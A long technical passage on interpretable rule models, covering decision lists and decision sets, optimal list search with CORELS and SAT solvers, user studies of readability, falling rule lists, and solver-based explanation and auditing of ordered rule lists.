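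A default rule can also make accuracy misleading when one class is rare. Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models*, use evolutionary search to extract rules from models that predict bankruptcies among small Italian firms. (The "default" in their title means financial failure.) Only 1.4% of their yearly records precede a bankruptcy, so a list containing only the rule "otherwise no bankruptcy" would be right 98.6% of the time but never identify a failing firm. They compare prediction models by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which would be only 50% for such a list.

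### Finding the best possible list

Evolutionary search doesn't guarantee that its list is the best available. CORELS, an algorithm by Angelino and colleagues, does guarantee this, but only among lists made from a fixed collection of rules. It scores each list by its error rate plus a penalty for each rule. A separate program mines the rules from the data beforehand, and CORELS chooses which to use and in what order.

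CORELS explores the possible lists as a tree, where each branch adds another rule at the end. Later rules can't correct a case that earlier rules have misclassified, so the errors and number of the earlier rules set a minimum for the objective of every list that starts with them. Suppose three rules misclassify 10% of all cases and the penalty is 0.01 per rule. Every list that starts with those rules then scores at least 0.13, so if CORELS already has a list that scores 0.12, it can discard the whole branch.

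Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT*, object that mining rules beforehand can miss rules that are useful only in a particular position. They build the rules and their order together, using a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Their formula describes a row of slots, each holding a condition, a conclusion or nothing, and tracks which training cases earlier rules have decided. The solver looks for the shortest list that classifies every training case correctly or, in another version, for the best balance between errors and length.

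They illustrate the idea with eight cases, four of which belong to class H:

| Rule | Cases matched | Stand-alone accuracy | Cases decided | Accuracy in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then H | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| If B, then not H | 3 | 67% | 2 | 100% |
| If C, then H | 4 | 75% | 2 | 100% |
| Otherwise not H | 8 | 50% | 2 | 100% |

A mining program that required 80% accuracy would reject the rules for B and C, although both are always right in this list. A program that required only a minimum number of matching cases might keep them. So how much CORELS misses depends on how the mining program filters its rules.

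This list isn't the shortest possible, although Yu and colleagues describe it as optimal. Its size is 7 if every condition and every conclusion counts as one. The list "if A, then H; if C and not B, then H; otherwise not H" has a size of 6 and also classifies all eight cases correctly. Both of its regular rules are right wherever they match, so this example doesn't need rules that depend on their position. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments.

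The experiments used 71 data sets, each prepared in 15 ways, which gave 1,065 benchmarks with a limit of 30 minutes each. The table shows results for models that are allowed some errors so that they can be shorter. The faster SAT method finds the rules for one class at a time and doesn't guarantee the best list.

| Method | Benchmarks solved | Average size | Average explanation size |
|---|---|---|---|
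| CORELS | 1,016 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| SAT lists, full search | 688 | 2.3 | not given |
| SAT lists, one class at a time | 827 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| SAT decision sets | 898 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

CORELS solved the most benchmarks. Yu and colleagues report that the faster SAT method was often significantly more accurate than CORELS. Its accuracy averaged 69.9%, compared with 67.6% for the decision sets. They attribute its advantage over CORELS to a finer measure of size, which counts conditions as well as rules. The size averages cover only the benchmarks each method solved, so they aren't all based on the same problems.

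These results are weak evidence for the value of rules that depend on their position. A list with a single one-condition rule and a default has a size of 3, and the SAT lists averaged 2.4, so most of them can't have had more than one regular rule. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) reports that simple greedy methods have often reached or come close to the optimum where researchers have been able to calculate it, which is another reason not to expect too much from exact search.

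Lists that must classify every training case correctly are longer, and their order has clearer effects. The optimal lists had an average size of 9.1, compared with 23.3 for the smallest decision sets, and test accuracy was about 80% for both. But explaining one prediction took 7.0 conditions and conclusions for a list and 3.3 for a set. Yu and colleagues count one matching rule for a set, but for a list they count the conditions of every rule up to the one that fires, because the explanation must show why the earlier rules didn't fire.

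By this measure, the ordered list for the 11-digit multiplexer has size 41 and the unordered set has size 80. The average explanation has size 26 for the list and 5 for the set. The list's average is partly an artefact of the measure, which gives rule 8 an explanation of size 33. Rule 8 doesn't overlap with any of the seven rules before it, so its own four conditions and conclusion would be enough. The default decides half of the inputs, and explaining it does require information from an earlier rule, but only the one whose address matches the input.

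## The Stanford reading test: ordered lists against unordered sets

Yu and colleagues calculated that explaining a prediction takes about twice as many conditions in an ordered list as in an unordered set. Lakkaraju and colleagues had already compared the two forms in a user study, published in 2016 with their method for learning decision sets. Students who read a decision set understood it far better than students who read a decision list, but the questions were the kind for which rule order is most awkward.

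### Two models and twelve questions

The readers were 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford who already knew how "and", "or" and if-then-else statements work. Each student saw only one model, either a decision set or a Bayesian decision list. Both models were learned from the records of about 150,000 patients, each with one of six diagnoses.

A Bayesian decision list has the same form as Rivest's lists, but a statistical method chooses the rules and their order. Letham, Rudin and colleagues developed the method to predict strokes. The user first states roughly how many rules the list should have and how many conditions should be in each rule. Lists close to these values get a higher prior probability. The method then searches for a list with a high posterior probability, which combines this prior with how well the list fits the data. For the comparison, Lakkaraju and colleagues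 tried values from 2 to 25 for each setting and picked a list that was accurate and interpretable by their own measures.

Ten of the twelve questions were true-or-false. Each gave a few facts about an imaginary patient and asked whether the reader could be absolutely sure of a particular diagnosis. The other two asked the reader to describe in plain language all the patients to whom the model assigns a particular disease. Two evaluators marked every description, and Lakkaraju and colleagues excluded those on which the evaluators disagreed.

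| Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average words in a correct description | 31 | 121 |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Average time for a true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

The first row is based on a small sample. The 47 students wrote 94 descriptions, and the evaluators agreed on 84 of them (89.36%). The published percentages fit 34 correct descriptions out of 42 for the set and 7 out of 42 for the list. If those counts are right, the average time and word count for the list come from only seven descriptions. Disagreements between evaluators still can't explain the gap in accuracy. Even if all ten omitted descriptions had correctly described the list, its share would have been only about 33%.

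The gap in the true-or-false answers looks smaller partly because students who guess are right 50% of the time. If students guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to about 94% of the questions about the set and 64% of those about the list. The 8-second difference in speed on these questions is the weakest result, since it is only about twice its standard error.

### What readers forget

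A common mistake with both models was to describe only one rule when several led to the same disease. Students also overlooked conditions in the set, and with the list they forgot that a rule applies only if no earlier rule applies. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that students mostly described both kinds of model as a collection of separate conditions, which is correct only for a set.

The diagnosis list from the first section shows how much a correct description has to include. It has six rules and ends with "otherwise diabetes":

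| Rule | Own conditions | Length with all earlier conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Respiratory illness, smoker and at least 50: lung cancer | 3 | 3 |
| 2. At risk of depression: depression | 1 | 4 |
| 3. High body mass index and at least 60: diabetes | 2 | 6 |
| 4. Headaches and dizziness: depression | 2 | 8 |
| 5. Many visits to the doctor: diabetes | 1 | 9 |
| 6. Disposition to tiredness: depression | 1 | 10 |

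Three rules lead to a diagnosis of depression. Patients at risk of depression get this diagnosis unless they match rule 1. Patients who are not at risk but have headaches and dizziness get it if they match neither rule 1 nor rule 3. If tiredness is the only one of the three signs, the patient must not match rules 1, 3 or 5. A student's answer would therefore count as wrong if it said only that the model diagnoses depression in patients who are at risk of it, have headaches and dizziness, or tend to be tired.

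Some students used one disease to describe another, for example by writing that a patient without a diagnosis of lung cancer is likely to have depression. This is wrong because it leaves out what the patient must have to match a depression rule. It does reflect part of how the list works, because only rule 1 leads to lung cancer, so "no diagnosis of lung cancer" correctly means that rule 1 has failed.

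### Counting the conditions of earlier rules

The last column of the table follows the length measure that Lakkaraju and colleagues use for lists. The length of a rule is the number of its own conditions plus the conditions of every rule before it:

length in the list = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₖ

where ℓₖ is the number of conditions printed in the k-th rule. In a decision set, a rule's length is just ℓₖ. The six rules above have 1.7 conditions each on average as printed, but an average length of 6.7 under this measure. The decision set that Lakkaraju and colleagues print beside this list has seven rules and 18 conditions, so its average is 2.6. The list is shorter on the page (10 conditions against 18) and more than twice as long by the measure.

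The same reversal probably applies to the models in the main comparison. The set had 12 rules with an average length of 3.17, or 38 printed conditions. The list had 11 rules with an average length of 8.46, but only about 16 printed conditions if its rules were all about equally long. If the students read these models, most of them misdescribed the list even though it had much less text, so the amount of text can't explain their difficulty.

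The measure is a rough estimate of a reader's work, and it often overstates it. Rule 6 has a length of 10, but rules 2 and 4 also lead to depression, so someone who only wants to know the diagnosis can ignore their three conditions. In GAssist's two-class lists, a reader can ignore every earlier rule, yet the measure would still count their conditions. The measure can also understate the difficulty, because a rule with several conditions can fail in several ways. A patient who reaches rule 4 has failed at least one of rule 1's three conditions and at least one of rule 3's two.

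### More than order differed

The two models came from different algorithms and differed in more than order. Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned their own method to produce at most 15 rules, with little overlap and at least one rule for every disease. The resulting set had rules for all six diseases, while the Bayesian list had rules for only four and left out two rare blood cancers. The list also left 18% of patients to its default, compared with 13% for the set.

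The students might not have done so well with a set from another algorithm. On the same data, the CN2 program produced an unordered set of 38 rules averaging 9.78 conditions each, or about 370 in total. The students didn't see that model, so we don't know whether they would have understood it better than the 11-rule list. A cleaner test would present one model in both forms, with identical predictions. The unordered version would have to state the exclusions that the list leaves unstated, so the test would show whether readers find longer rules or unstated exclusions easier to understand.

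The marking may also have favoured the set. A correct description had to cover all the rules for a disease and respect their logical structure, but the guidelines don't cover overlaps between rules for different diseases. In the printed set, one rule diagnoses depression in patients who are at risk of it and have had it before. Another diagnoses lung cancer in smokers of at least 50 with a respiratory illness. A patient can match both, and the diagnosis then depends on a tie-breaker that the rules don't show. A student could ignore this and still get full marks, but would lose marks for ignoring the equivalent exclusion in the list. The effect on the results is probably modest, since the tie-breaker and the default together decided at most 22% of cases.

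The students were used to formal logic but had no medical training, and they first saw their model during the test. Practice might reduce the mistakes with lists, because a teacher could point out the specific error of forgetting the earlier rules. Doctors might do better because they know more about the diseases, or worse because they might read a rule as a medical claim ("older, heavier patients get diabetes") and forget its place in the list.

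### Certainty from a few facts, or a diagnosis from all of them

Both types of question made the students consider many possible patients at once. Suppose a reader of the list knows only that a patient is at risk of depression. Rule 2 matches, but the patient could also be a 55-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness, so the answer to "can you be absolutely sure?" is no. If the reader also learns that the patient doesn't smoke, the answer becomes yes. Such questions can be hard even for a computer when the list is long. *No silver bullet* argues that the explanations people find by inspecting a model can contain any number of unnecessary features.

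Lakkaraju and colleagues defend these questions on the grounds that people often have to make decisions with partial information, as a doctor does while waiting for test results. But someone checking a past decision usually has the complete record, and then a list is easy to use, because the reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that matches. A 62-year-old non-smoker with a high body mass index who isn't at risk of depression fails rules 1 and 2 and matches rule 3, so the rest of the list doesn't matter. In the printed set, the reader would have to check all seven rules to be sure no second rule matches.

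*Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) makes a similar distinction between working from a case to its outcome and working from an outcome back to the conditions that lead to it. It also cites a 1986 experiment by Vessey and Weber in which structured if-then-else text worked better than decision trees and tables when people had to find the conditions for a particular action. This is some evidence that "else" isn't always an obstacle, although the experiment didn't compare if-then-else text with unordered rules.

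The Stanford results are therefore most relevant to an auditor who asks which people a model treats in a certain way. They don't show that lists are bad for checking individual decisions.

### Lists that allow an early stop

Wang and Rudin (2015), in *Falling Rule Lists*, give the order of the rules a meaning that readers can use. A falling rule list predicts the risk of a single outcome, and the risk has to decrease from each rule to the next. Their example estimates the risk that a breast tumour is malignant:

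| Rule | Patients decided | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Irregular shape and at least 60 | 230 | 85% |
| 2. Spiculated (spiky) margin and at least 45 | 64 | 78% |
| 3. Ill-defined margin and at least 60 | 39 | 69% |
| 4. Irregular shape | 153 | 63% |
| 5. Lobular shape and density of at least 2 | 63 | 40% |
| 6. Round shape and at least 60 | 46 | 26% |
| Otherwise | 366 | 10% |

A doctor who only wants to find patients with a risk above 50% can stop after rule 4. The first four rules contain seven conditions and pick out 486 of the 961 patients, including about 370 of the 445 malignant tumours, based on the printed risks. A reader who traces every patient to the matching rule checks about four rules per patient on average.

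The meaning of each rule still depends on its position. Rule 4 mentions only an irregular shape, but rule 1 has already covered all such patients who are 60 or older, so rule 4 applies only to younger ones. Among all patients with irregular tumours, the risk is between 74% and 79%, depending on which of them rule 2 has already covered, compared with the 63% printed beside rule 4.

But the error can go in only one direction. If a patient matches rule 4, then either rule 4 or an earlier rule decides the case, and every earlier rule assigns a higher risk. The reader can therefore be sure that the list gives this patient a risk of at least 63%, without knowing anything else about the patient or reading another rule. A patient who fails the first four rules has a predicted risk of at most 40%. An ordinary list gives no such guarantee. The guarantee would be enough to answer many questions like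 those in the Stanford test, provided they were about a minimum risk and not an exact one.

Wang and Rudin accept that forcing the risks to fall sometimes reduces accuracy, though generally not by much. The form also requires a single outcome that can be ranked by risk. It wouldn't work directly for six diagnoses, because being unlikely to have lung cancer doesn't make a patient more or less likely to have depression. They argue that the lists are readable mainly because doctors already look for the most serious conditions first. They also mention a study in which medical experts were more willing to use models whose predictions changed in a consistent direction with each input. This is encouraging, but the study concerns single inputs rather than the order of a whole list.

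### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Larger experiments have since studied unordered sets. For *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site and kept the 367 who passed a practice test and didn't take unusually long over any question. Participants used decision sets to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. They had to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact would affect whether a recommendation was correct.

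The table shows how much longer correct answers took on average when Lage and colleagues made one change to the set:

| Change to the decision set | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each conclusion | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Concepts written out in the rules, not defined separately | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
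| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

New concepts had the clearest effect. Repetition had no statistically significant effect in either setting. The evidence on size is slightly inconsistent, because the article's text attributes the significant effects to the meals, while the values in its table point to the medicines. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. Participants took longer and made more mistakes on questions about changing a fact than on questions that asked them to work out a recommendation.

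Participants were faster when the conditions stayed in the rules than when they had to look up a name. A list might therefore not be easier to read if the exclusion in rule 1 had a name, such as "older smoker with lung trouble", that every later rule used. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a fuller account of the same experiments, describes sets in which each named concept appeared only twice, so a name might be more useful if a reader needed it ten times. Spelling out the exclusions would repeat the same conditions in many rules. Repetition had no clear effect on response times, though the experiments didn't test rules with long chains of exclusions.

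Lage and colleagues suggest that designers should worry less about repeated conditions and more about length and new concepts. This casts some doubt on Lakkaraju and colleagues' efforts to reduce overlap, at least as a way to speed up reading. These experiments didn't measure another problem with overlap, which is that a reader needs a tie-breaker when two matching rules disagree.

Layout also matters. Yuan and colleagues found that people read rule sets much faster, with no loss of accuracy, when each feature had its own column. Replacing the text of conditions with small graphics also helped, but less. They left ordered lists for later work. Counting rules or conditions does not capture these effects. Lage, in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, let people's responses guide the choice of model and found signs that the best measure of simplicity varied with the data set.

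### Plausible rules and misplaced trust

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) distinguish comprehensible models, which people apply with few mistakes, from plausible models, which people are likely to accept. The Stanford study measured something close to comprehensibility. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested plausibility by asking people which of two rules was more plausible, a short one or a longer one that usually covered a similar number of cases.

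Fürnkranz and colleagues found no general preference for short rules. People tended to prefer the longer rule for mushrooms (rank correlation of 0.37 between length and preference) and for the quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no clear difference for traffic accidents or films. Part of the preference for longer rules came from misunderstanding "and", which some readers take to mean that either condition will do. When the researchers added test questions to screen out such readers, the correlation fell to 0.28 for mushrooms and the preference disappeared for cities. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities. If so many people misread "and", it is less surprising that the Stanford students had trouble with "else".

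None of this shows that the preferred rules were better. People may accept a long rule because it sounds fuller, just as they may accept the third rule of the diagnosis list because it looks complete. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but also made users over-rely on the system. Short explanations, or none, avoided the over-reliance but reduced trust. The Stanford study didn't record how confident the students were, so it is unclear whether those who misread the list realized it.

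Printing statistics beside the rules can also mislead readers. In a further experiment with films, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed participants how many cases each rule matched and how often it was right. Participants favoured rules with a higher percentage of right answers but ignored the number of cases. In one pair, a rule was right on 518 of 995 films (52%) and the other on 29 of 55 (53%). The second percentage is slightly higher, but its standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for the first.

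These rules came from association mining and a greedy search, not from evolution, but readers could make the same mistake with a barely tested XCS rule or a rule near the end of a BioHEL list.

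## Explaining and checking ordered lists with a logic solver

Most of the descriptions the Stanford students wrote of an ordered list were wrong. A computer can answer the same kind of question exactly, because a list of if-then rules translates directly into a logical formula. In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva give such formulas to a SAT solver, the kind of program Yu and colleagues used to build lists. When no values satisfy a formula, the solver proves it, so its answers cover every possible input, including those outside a data set.

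### When a rule fires

Let ℓₖ(x) be true if case x satisfies the conditions printed in rule k. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", rule k fires on x exactly when this formula is true:

φₖ(x) = ¬ℓ₁(x) ∧ ¬ℓ₂(x) ∧ … ∧ ¬ℓₖ₋₁(x) ∧ ℓₖ(x)

The formula φⱼ is true when rule j's conditions hold and no earlier rule matches, so it describes the rule's effective coverage. The list outputs a class when φⱼ is true for some rule j that predicts that class.

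### Two kinds of explanation

The abductive explanations mentioned in the first section answer the question "why this output?" In symbols, an abductive explanation for a case v with output c is a set of features X such that

for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then the output for x is c

and no feature in X is superfluous. A contrastive explanation answers the question "what would have to change?" It is a set of features Y such that

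for some x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and the output for x is not c

and again no feature in Y is superfluous.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva illustrate both with a list over five features, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2:

| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| 1. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | negative |
| 2. If x₃ is not 1 | positive |
| Otherwise | negative |

If all five features are 1, rule 1 fires and the output is negative. One abductive explanation is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the conditions of the rule that fired. Another is x₃ = 1 alone, even though x₃ does not appear in rule 1, because rule 2 can't fire when x₃ is 1 and the other two rules give the negative class.

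A program can find such an explanation by starting with all five values fixed and freeing them one at a time. After each step, the solver looks for a case that has the remaining fixed values but a different output. If there is no such case, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the program fixes it again. In this example, the program can free x₁ and x₂, has to keep x₃ fixed, and can free x₄ and x₅, which leaves x₃ = 1. If it tries x₃ first, it ends up with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. No condition can be removed from either explanation, but the first is shorter, and which one the program finds depends on the order in which it tries the features.

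The contrastive explanations are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}. To get a positive output, x₃ has to change so that rule 2 matches, and x₁ or x₂ has to change so that rule 1 doesn't. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, changing the features in the contrastive explanation could still change the output, so the abductive explanation wouldn't guarantee it.

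A program can use this relationship to find all the explanations of a case. It proposes a small set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation found so far. If fixing those features guarantees the output, the set is a new abductive explanation. If not, the solver's counterexample leads to a new contrastive one. The search ends when no sets are left to propose.

The list for predicting reoffending from the first section has the same structure. For the 19-year-old man with five prior offences, his sex and age together are one abductive explanation, because they satisfy the first rule. His five offences alone are another, because the list predicts "yes" for anyone with more than three. If a court told him only which rule fired, he might wrongly conclude that a woman with the same record would have got "no".

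### Why the rule that fired may be a poor explanation

The second example from Ignatiev and Marques-Silva is a list that outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ and x₄ are both 1. They made it by copying the paths of a decision tree into rules and adding a default. The last column counts how many of the 16 possible inputs each rule decides:

| Rule | Output | Inputs decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0 | 0 | 4 |
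| 2. x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3. x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4. x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5. x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7. x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Otherwise | 1 | 0 |

For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, rule 6 fires. It has four conditions, but x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 are enough to guarantee the output. The superfluous conditions come from the way the list divides the inputs, not from rule order, because the first seven rules don't overlap and a reader can interpret each one separately. A list of two regular rules and a default ("if x₁ and x₂, then 1; if x₃ and x₄, then 1; otherwise 0") gives the same output for all 16 inputs.

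Together, the first seven rules match every input, so the default never fires. It is a shadowed rule, although no single earlier rule covers all the inputs it matches. An auditor who compared rules only in pairs would miss this.

The conditions of the rule that fired can also be too few to guarantee its output. *No silver bullet*, by the same two researchers, includes a list whose second rule outputs 0 if x₂, x₄ and x₆ are all 1. These conditions don't guarantee 0, because the first rule outputs 1 whenever x₁ and x₃ are both 1. In the paper's example, one correct explanation is x₃ = 0, x₄ = 1 and x₆ = 1. It adds x₃ = 0, which keeps the first rule from firing, and drops x₂, because a later rule also outputs 0 when x₄ and x₆ are both 1.

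*No silver bullet* gives a procedure people can follow by hand. They take every feature in the rule that fired and then, for each earlier rule with a different output, add one feature that stops that rule from firing. Together, these features guarantee the output.

The procedure can still leave unnecessary features in an explanation, as another list in *No silver bullet* shows. The list's third rule fires because x₂ and x₄ are 1, and two earlier rules fail because x₁ is 0, so the procedure gives x₁, x₂ and x₄. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that x₄ is unnecessary because a later rule would give the same output, and they give x₁ and x₂ as the explanation.

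In the published list, however, x₁ = 0 is enough by itself to guarantee an output of 1. It disables every regular rule that outputs 0. Two later rules, "x₄ is 0 or x₆ is 1" and "x₄ is 0 or x₆ is 0", both output 1 and together match every input, so the default can't fire either. A solver would have found this, but unless the list contains a misprint, two specialists overlooked it in a list of eight rules, which supports their article's argument that people can't reliably explain lists by hand.

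### Why lists are hard in theory

In theory, a method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient method can check a proposed proof of "yes". The hardest problems in NP are NP-complete, and an efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for every problem in NP, making P equal to NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different.

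Asking whether a list can ever output a given class is NP-complete. It is in NP because anyone who claims that the list can output the class only has to present an input, which a program can run through the list. To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva translate the standard NP-complete problem into it. That problem asks whether any true-or-false values satisfy an "and" of several clauses, each of which is an "or". An example is

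(p or q) and (not p or r) and (not q or not r)

For each clause, they write a rule that fires when the clause is false:

| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| p or q | If not p and not q, then negative |
| not p or r | If p and not r, then negative |
| not q or not r | If q and r, then negative |
| | Otherwise positive |

The list outputs "positive" only if no rule fires, meaning every clause is true. Setting p and r to true and q to false makes every clause true. Three attributes have eight combinations, but a hundred have about 10³⁰, and no known method always avoids something close to an exhaustive search. Since only the default outputs "positive" here, deciding whether a default rule can ever fire is just as hard.

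Finding a single abductive explanation would also show whether the list can ever output "positive". Take a case that the first rule classifies as negative. If the list can never output "positive", the only abductive explanation is the empty set, because no features need to be fixed. If it can, the explanation must contain at least one feature. An efficient method for finding explanations would therefore solve an NP-complete problem, so no such method exists unless P = NP. Many of the proofs in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) rely on this link between explaining a model and deciding whether it always gives the same output. *No silver bullet* proves a related result for contrastive explanations, showing that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change to a given case would change the output.

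Explanations are also hard to find for decision sets. All the regular rules in the list above give the same class, so their order makes no difference, and the list is already a decision set with a default. The problem is hard because the default applies only when all the other rules fail. A rule for the negative class can also have conditions that the output doesn't need, if other negative rules cover the remaining cases, and finding such conditions requires checking the rules together. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that abductive explanations for lists and sets remain hard to find even if no rule has more than three conditions.

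Decision trees are easier to explain than ordered lists because each path from the root to a leaf states every condition a case must meet to reach that leaf. To test whether some fixed values guarantee an output, a program removes the branches that contradict them and checks whether the remaining leaves all give the same class. This test is fast even for a large tree, and repeating it while freeing one feature at a time produces an abductive explanation. Finding the shortest such explanation is NP-hard even for trees.

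The paths of a tree can still contain unnecessary conditions. *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*, by Huang and Marques-Silva, gives the example of a published tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease. One path tests five features, but an age over 5 and a "zone" of 0 are enough to guarantee the diagnosis. Their method replaces the paths of a tree with shorter rules like this one. The resulting decision set needs no default, and each rule is already an abductive explanation. The rules never contradict each other because each one guarantees the output of the same tree. The method needs a tree to start from, so it doesn't directly help someone who already has an ordered list.

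The hardness results for lists have useful exceptions. Ordyniak and colleagues show that the difficulty depends mainly on the number of rules, so lists with few rules are manageable even if they have many features. They also give an efficient method for finding a shortest contrastive explanation when the rules and the explanation are both short. Its running time grows as

aᵏ × (size of the list)²

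where a is the largest number of conditions in a rule and k is the largest explanation size allowed. The method takes each rule with a different output in turn, changes the features needed to make it match, and then disables any earlier rule that still fires by changing one of that rule's conditions. In the five-feature example, it would change x₃ to satisfy rule 2, notice that rule 1 still fires, and try x₁ and x₂ in turn.

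### What happened on real data

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested their approach on 72 data sets. They split each one into five parts and learned five lists, leaving out a different part each time, which gave 360 lists of 6 to 2,055 rules. The largest formula had almost four million clauses. On a laptop, the program found every abductive and contrastive explanation for every case in the data within the 1,800 seconds allowed per list. Finding just one explanation took negligible time.

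| | Abductive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations per list | 16 to 72,838 | 23 to 248,825 |
| Average number per case | 1 to 22.7 | 1 to 20.8 |
| Average length in features | 1 to 15.8 | no more than 2.8 |

This is consistent with the theory, which concerns worst-case lists. Lists learned from data evidently have enough structure for modern solvers to exploit. The short contrastive explanations also suggest that many of these lists are close to the manageable case Ordyniak and colleagues identified, at least for contrastive questions.

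Most cases had only one abductive explanation and several contrastive ones. Some abductive explanations were too long to help readers much. The operators at REHAU wanted two or three sentences, which is too short for an explanation that fixes 16 values, even if all 16 are necessary.

Explanations can be shorter if they carry a weaker guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva discuss probabilistic explanations, which fix some feature values and require the output to stay the same for only a chosen share of the inputs with those values. In one of their examples, fixing a single feature preserves the output for 15 of 16 inputs, which is enough if the user requires 90%. However, the calculation weights every possible input equally, and the exceptional input might be common in practice.

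The 360 lists came from CN2, which doesn't use evolutionary search. The method applies equally to lists from GAssist or BioHEL, because the formula depends only on the finished rules and their order. The BioHEL models described earlier have up to about 330 rules, which is within the range of sizes tested. Running times and explanation lengths might differ, since evolved rules may overlap more or have more conditions.

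The experiments treated every value as a separate category, even for measured quantities such as age, so an explanation could fix an age at exactly 43 but could not limit it to a range. For rules with intervals, the formula can include statements such as "age is over 10" and "age is over 20", along with the fact that the second implies the first.

The formula for φₖ doesn't fit systems in which several rules determine an output together. For XCS, a solver would have to handle the weighted averages as well as the conditions. A Holland-style system fits only if an auditor can convert it into a fixed ordered list, as described earlier. Fuzzy rules don't fit directly either, because a case can match them partially.

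### Measuring overlap in unordered rules

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, use a solver to find out when a reader can trust a single rule in a decision set. If a rule doesn't overlap with any rule for another class, its conditions guarantee its output. If no rules for different classes overlap anywhere in the set, and no condition in the rule is redundant, the rule's conditions are an abductive explanation that a reader can take directly from the rule.

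A condition can be redundant because the rule's other conditions already guarantee it, or because another rule gives the same output for the cases it excludes. In a constructed example, one rule requires a salary above 0 and an age above 10. Only people aged 18 or over have a salary in this example, so the age condition adds nothing. The rule also excludes people of size 140, but another rule gives the same output for people of that size with a salary, so dropping the exclusion leaves the model unchanged. A reader who knows the fact about salaries can spot the first redundancy within the rule, but has to look at other rules to spot the second.

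They tested decision sets from two rule-learning programs. Among pairs of rules with different classes, about half overlapped in sets from Orange, the toolkit that also supplied the CN2 lists, and 99% overlapped in sets from Boomer. Boomer's result is expected, because it deliberately combines many overlapping rules to improve accuracy. The Orange result is more worrying for readers, because these sets averaged 175 rules.

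These figures seem to conflict with those of Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose tie-breaker and default together decided at most 22% of cases. The two studies used different learning methods and measured different things. Lakkaraju and colleagues counted cases in their data, while Siala and colleagues counted two rules as overlapping if any possible input matches both. Their formulas ruled out contradictions within one feature, such as a length of 17 that is also over 30, but not unlikely combinations of different features, so some of the overlaps may never affect a real case.

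### A procedure for auditing a list

An audit of an ordered list can combine these solver checks with counts from data. The auditor should first extend the formula with known facts about the inputs, such as that nobody under 18 has a salary. Otherwise, the solver may report problems that arise only for people who can't exist.

The first check finds shadowed rules. For each rule k, the solver looks for an input that makes φₖ true. If there is none, the rule is shadowed and the auditor can delete it without changing any output. If there is one, the solver returns it as an example of a case the rule decides, which may help the auditor understand what the rule is for. When rules 1 and 2 of the constructed example in the first section change places, the formula for "if A and B, then 1" becomes "not A, and A and B", a contradiction, so the rule is shadowed. A rule that never fires on the training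 data, such as one of GAssist's spare rules, isn't necessarily shadowed.

Next, without using the solver, the auditor runs the data through the list and tabulates how many cases each rule matches and how many it decides, with the rule's accuracy on each group. The table shows which rules decide very few cases and which are accurate only because of the rules before them. Cases held back from training are better for this, since the learning method chose the rules to fit the training cases.

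The auditor can then try deleting each rule and have the solver look for an input on which the original and shortened lists disagree. If it finds none, the rule is redundant. Otherwise, the auditor can use the data to count how many real cases the deletion would affect. The auditor should delete only one rule at a time. In the eight-rule example, removing either rule 7 or the default changes no output, but removing both leaves four inputs without an answer. The same comparison can confirm that a shorter rewritten list is equivalent to the original.

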